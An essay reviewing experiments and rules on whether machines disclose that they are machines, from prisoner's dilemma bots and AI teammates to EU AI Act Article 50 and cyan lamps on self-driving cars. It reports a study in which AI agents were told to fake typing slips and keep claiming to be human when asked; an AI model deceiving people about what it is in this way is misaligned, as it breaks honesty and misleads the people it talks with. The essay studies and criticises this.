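In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played with a person and the rest with a bot. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the others. The bot ran a learning program called S++, which rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection.

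People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with other people. The bots kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between people declined as the game went on. But people cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Disclosure lowered cooperation with the bot by about ten percentage points, which cancelled its advantage over human partners. By the end of the game, people cooperated as often with the disclosed bot as with each other, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

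The label made no significant difference to people's first move. From the second round, they were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, even if it had just cooperated with them, and the gap persisted throughout. Another 190 people were told that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but they behaved essentially the same as people who had not read this advice.

Honesty and efficiency therefore conflicted. People who cooperated more with the bot also tended to earn more, so some of them might have been better off not knowing what it was. But a bot can't ask people whether they mind being deceived, because asking would reveal the deception. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggested that people could agree on a general policy beforehand, and pointed out that orchestras hold auditions behind a screen to prevent discrimination. The comparison is not very close, because the jury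 at a blind audition, unlike someone playing with a hidden bot, knows that something is being hidden.

In a response in Nature Middle East (2019), the AI ethics researcher Mittelstadt said he hoped people would have a right to know in most situations whether they are interacting with a machine. At a minimum, he wanted that right wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

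Hiding bots may also stop working once people know that it happens. Suppose half of all partners are bots, nobody can tell which, and cooperation falls in proportion to people's suspicion, by ten points when they are certain a partner is a bot. People would suspect every partner equally, so cooperation would fall by five points with each one, human or bot. With full disclosure, it would fall by ten points with bots and not at all with humans. The average loss is the same, but hiding the bots shifts half of it onto humans.

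The study is now mostly of historical interest because its bot only chose moves. In the experiment with fair agents, which could talk, students who knew they were playing with machines cooperated as much as they did with people.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

Some of the machine penalty may reflect what experimenters leave out of their instructions. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed 160 experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the money a machine earned. The researchers then ran their own experiment with 1,198 people, 899 of whom each chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner. One of the two was better for the person choosing.

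| What the decision-maker knew about the partner | How often they shared |
|---|---|
| It was another person | 30% |
| It was a machine whose earnings went to another participant | 24% |
| It was a machine whose earnings went to its programmer | 24% |
| It was a machine, with nothing said about its earnings | 14% |
| It was a machine that kept its earnings | 13% |
| It was a machine, and nobody received its earnings | 9% |

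When people didn't know who would get the machine's earnings, they shared about as rarely as when the machine kept its earnings. Telling them that another participant would receive the money closed nearly two thirds of the gap in sharing between that machine and a human partner. An agent that says "I'm an AI booking a table for Maria" may therefore get better treatment than one that says only "I'm an AI".

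The result may not hold in longer relationships. In this experiment the partner either did nothing or had already made a single move, so people had no later rounds to consider when deciding whether to share.

### When nobody can tell who did what

Labelling a program as human or AI made no detectable difference in a group experiment reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026). Each group had three people and one program. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among the four players. A player therefore got back only 0.375 tokens for each one contributed, while the other three gained 1.125 between them.

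Across 236 participants, average contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five tokens. Each person's contribution depended mainly on what they and the rest of the group had contributed in the previous round.

Mutzner and colleagues think this happened because players saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what any other player had put in. If the total fell, they could not tell whether the AI or a person had contributed less, so they had no reason to treat the AI differently. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' game, each player had one known partner and so knew who had defected.

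The explanation fits another result from the same study. Some programs always contributed everything, some contributed nothing, and the rest matched the group's previous average, but people's contributions did not differ significantly between the three types of program. If people did not noticeably react to a program that never contributed, it is not surprising that they did not react to its label either.

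The presence of other people may matter as much as the feedback. In a two-player game with a bot, cooperating helps only the bot. In these groups, two of the three other players were human, so someone who cared nothing for the AI would still give people 0.75 tokens for each token contributed. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the group game and showing each player's contribution.

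The figure of five tokens is probably too precise, because the main analysis accounted for repeated choices by the same person but not for people in the same group influencing one another. The players also could not talk, and an agent in a real team usually has a name next to its work.

### Imperfections that hide a machine

People may not notice an AI if nobody tells them about it. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into online groups of three, many of which included one or two AI agents. The groups discussed a task by text for ten minutes. The researchers instructed the agents to write casually, make occasional slips, correct themselves and keep posing as human if anyone asked. They also varied the timing of the agents' messages. The participants did not know that any of their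 teammates might be AI.

Afterwards, participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who knew more about AI did no better. Participants could easily tell supportive agents from argumentative ones. On average they trusted AI teammates slightly less than human ones (5.22 against 5.47 out of 7), so they apparently noticed some difference even though they couldn't reliably identify the AIs.

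The conversations contained enough evidence to identify the AI. In groups of two people and one AI, a statistical model did so 95% of the time, using measures such as vocabulary, tone and the frequency of small words like "the". People mostly relied on other signs. They became suspicious of teammates who replied quickly or seemed to follow a script, although these signs were weak evidence of who was an AI. They also took a conversational style as a sign of a person, but the agents were more conversational than the people.

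Yan and colleagues did not test agents without the deliberate slips, so the study does not show how much the slips helped. An agent may not need slips to pass as a person, since 59% of GPT-5's partners in the tangram game took it for one after the researchers told it to use short analogies.

The argument about copied imperfections became prominent with Google Duplex, an assistant that phones businesses to make bookings and says "um" and "ah". Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues wrote that a machine would ordinarily hesitate like this only to trick people into thinking it was human. People say "um" when they are searching for words, so listeners have good reason to take it as evidence of a person. A designer who adds it to a machine so that listeners will draw that conclusion is deceiving them, even if everything the machine says is true.

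One reply is that humanlike manners make a machine easier to use. A silence on the phone can make people think the call has dropped, and an "um" signals that they should wait. Someone who has already heard "I'm an automated assistant" is unlikely to think a person is speaking just because they hear an "um".

This is a good defence of humanlike manners that remain useful after people know the agent is a machine, such as an "um" that covers a real delay. It does not justify deliberate typing errors, which do not help a reader who knows that a program wrote the message. It also cannot justify telling an agent to keep pretending to be human when someone sincerely asks what it is.

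An agent's humanlike manners can mislead people even after they are told it is a machine. They may still expect it to have a person's strengths and weaknesses. If it pretends to hesitate, for example, they may think it is unsure of an answer when it is not. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, participants knew which of the two options was an AI, but when the AI had a name and appeared to type, fewer of them learned when to rely on it.

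### Voices that sound robotic

A machine could also disclose itself through the sound of its voice. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Barath Raghavan proposed in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that all talking AIs use a ring modulator, which multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. With a tone of 30 hertz, a part of the voice at 200 hertz becomes two parts, at 170 and 230 hertz. They suggested a standard tone between 30 and 80 hertz, with the effect at a strength of at least 20%.

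Many people already associate the sound with robots, because television producers used it for the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. Schneier and Raghavan argued that listeners could recognise it within a second in any language, so it would work for someone who joined a call halfway through. It also wouldn't limit how fluently the AI could speak.

Several commenters on the essay thought the samples sounded more like a bad connection than a robot. One with slight hearing loss found the stronger sample almost impossible to follow. Companies would need to test the effect with a wide range of listeners before choosing a standard.

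Schneier and Raghavan did not expect scammers to use the effect. But if only honest companies used it, scammers' voices could become more convincing. Suppose that of every 100 human-sounding callers, 60 are people, 38 are honest companies' AIs and two are scammers' AIs. Once the honest companies mark theirs, 60 of the remaining 62 (97%) are people. Listeners would have more reason to believe that an unmarked caller is human, even though the chance that the caller is an AI scammer would have risen from 2% to about 3%.

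### The legal duty in the European Union

Disclosure is already compulsory in much of the European Union's market. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and that later amendments postponed only certain duties. Article 50(1) requires companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that this must happen from the start of the first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The only grace period, which ended on 2 December, applied to a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

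The duty does not apply when it is obvious that the other party is an AI, and there is another exception for some law-enforcement systems. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) limits the first exception to cases that leave an average person with almost no doubt. A robotic voice makes it more obvious than a human-sounding one that the speaker is an AI. But for phone calls, the Commission gives a spoken statement at the start as an example of suitable disclosure and says that distinctive tones are not enough by themselves. A company that used the ring modulator would therefore be wise to have its agent also say at the start of a call that it is an AI.

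The guidelines also say that an agent should identify itself whenever someone asks, and should disclose whom it is acting for. Yan and colleagues' agents would fail the first requirement in a commercial product, though systems that serve only scientific research are exempt. The Commission's reason for the second requirement is accountability, but Von Schenk and colleagues' results suggest that naming the person represented could also make people more generous to the agents.

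The guidelines have a weaker status than the duty. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, says they will apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations are ready. Companies have had to comply with Article 50(1) since August, whether or not the guidelines apply.

This duty concerns what people know about the agent's identity, so an agent that has said it is a machine can still follow human conventions or use familiar manners. But a very human-like agent may have to say so more than once, because the guidelines call for another disclosure if the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused about what they are talking to.

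### Lamps on self-driving cars

Pedestrians can easily see that a robotaxi is driving itself when nobody is in the driver's seat, but it is harder to tell with a private car whose owner is behind the wheel looking at a phone. A pedestrian may try to catch the owner's eye, or wrongly conclude that a distracted person is driving. A lamp that lights up when the automated system takes over could prevent both mistakes.

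Mercedes-Benz received the first approvals for turquoise lamps that signal a car is driving itself, for tests in California and for production cars in Nevada from the 2026 model year. On October 23, 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, announced a proposal to allow them nationally. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that a car could have four to eight steady lamps. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* says they would switch on only when nobody inside had to watch the road. The lamps would be optional, so an unmarked car might still be driving itself.

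United Nations negotiators are working on a similar regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a September proposal that gives three reasons for the lamps: public acceptance, easier traffic enforcement and smoother passage for emergency vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a working draft mentions a tentative clause that would allow the lamps to be banned.

The lamps help other people predict a car only if automated cars have habits in common. Waymo's early cars gave way whenever there was a tie at a junction, so a lamp could have helped a driver who knew about this habit but didn't recognise the cars. But if one company's cars give way and another's take their turn assertively, a driver who has learned from the first company's cars will misjudge the second's, because both carry the same lamp.

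The same information can encourage people to exploit the car or discourage them, depending on how likely they think automated cars are to stop. In the crossing game, the pedestrian should step out if she thinks the chance that the car won't stop is below about one in 1,000. Suppose she puts that chance at one in 500 for an unmarked car, because the driver might be distracted, and at one in 5,000 for an automated one. She would wait for the unmarked car but step out in front of the one with the lamp. If she distrusted automated cars and thought the chance that one wouldn't stop was one in 100, the lamp would give her more reason to wait.

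People could already recognise the robotaxis in the previous section, so the complaints about them cannot show how much difference a mark makes. The California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) says that the state granted the permit specifically to study how other road users interact with the lamps, but published results are hard to find.

A useful experiment would run the same cars on the same roads with the lamps working on half of the trips, chosen at random. Researchers could count how often other drivers cut in and how often pedestrians without priority step out, and test how early people correctly judge whether the car will stop. If the lamps led to more cutting in and stepping out and to earlier correct judgments, they would be making the cars both easier to exploit and easier to predict. The experiment would need to last for months, because people can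 infer little from a new lamp until they have learned how the cars that carry it behave.
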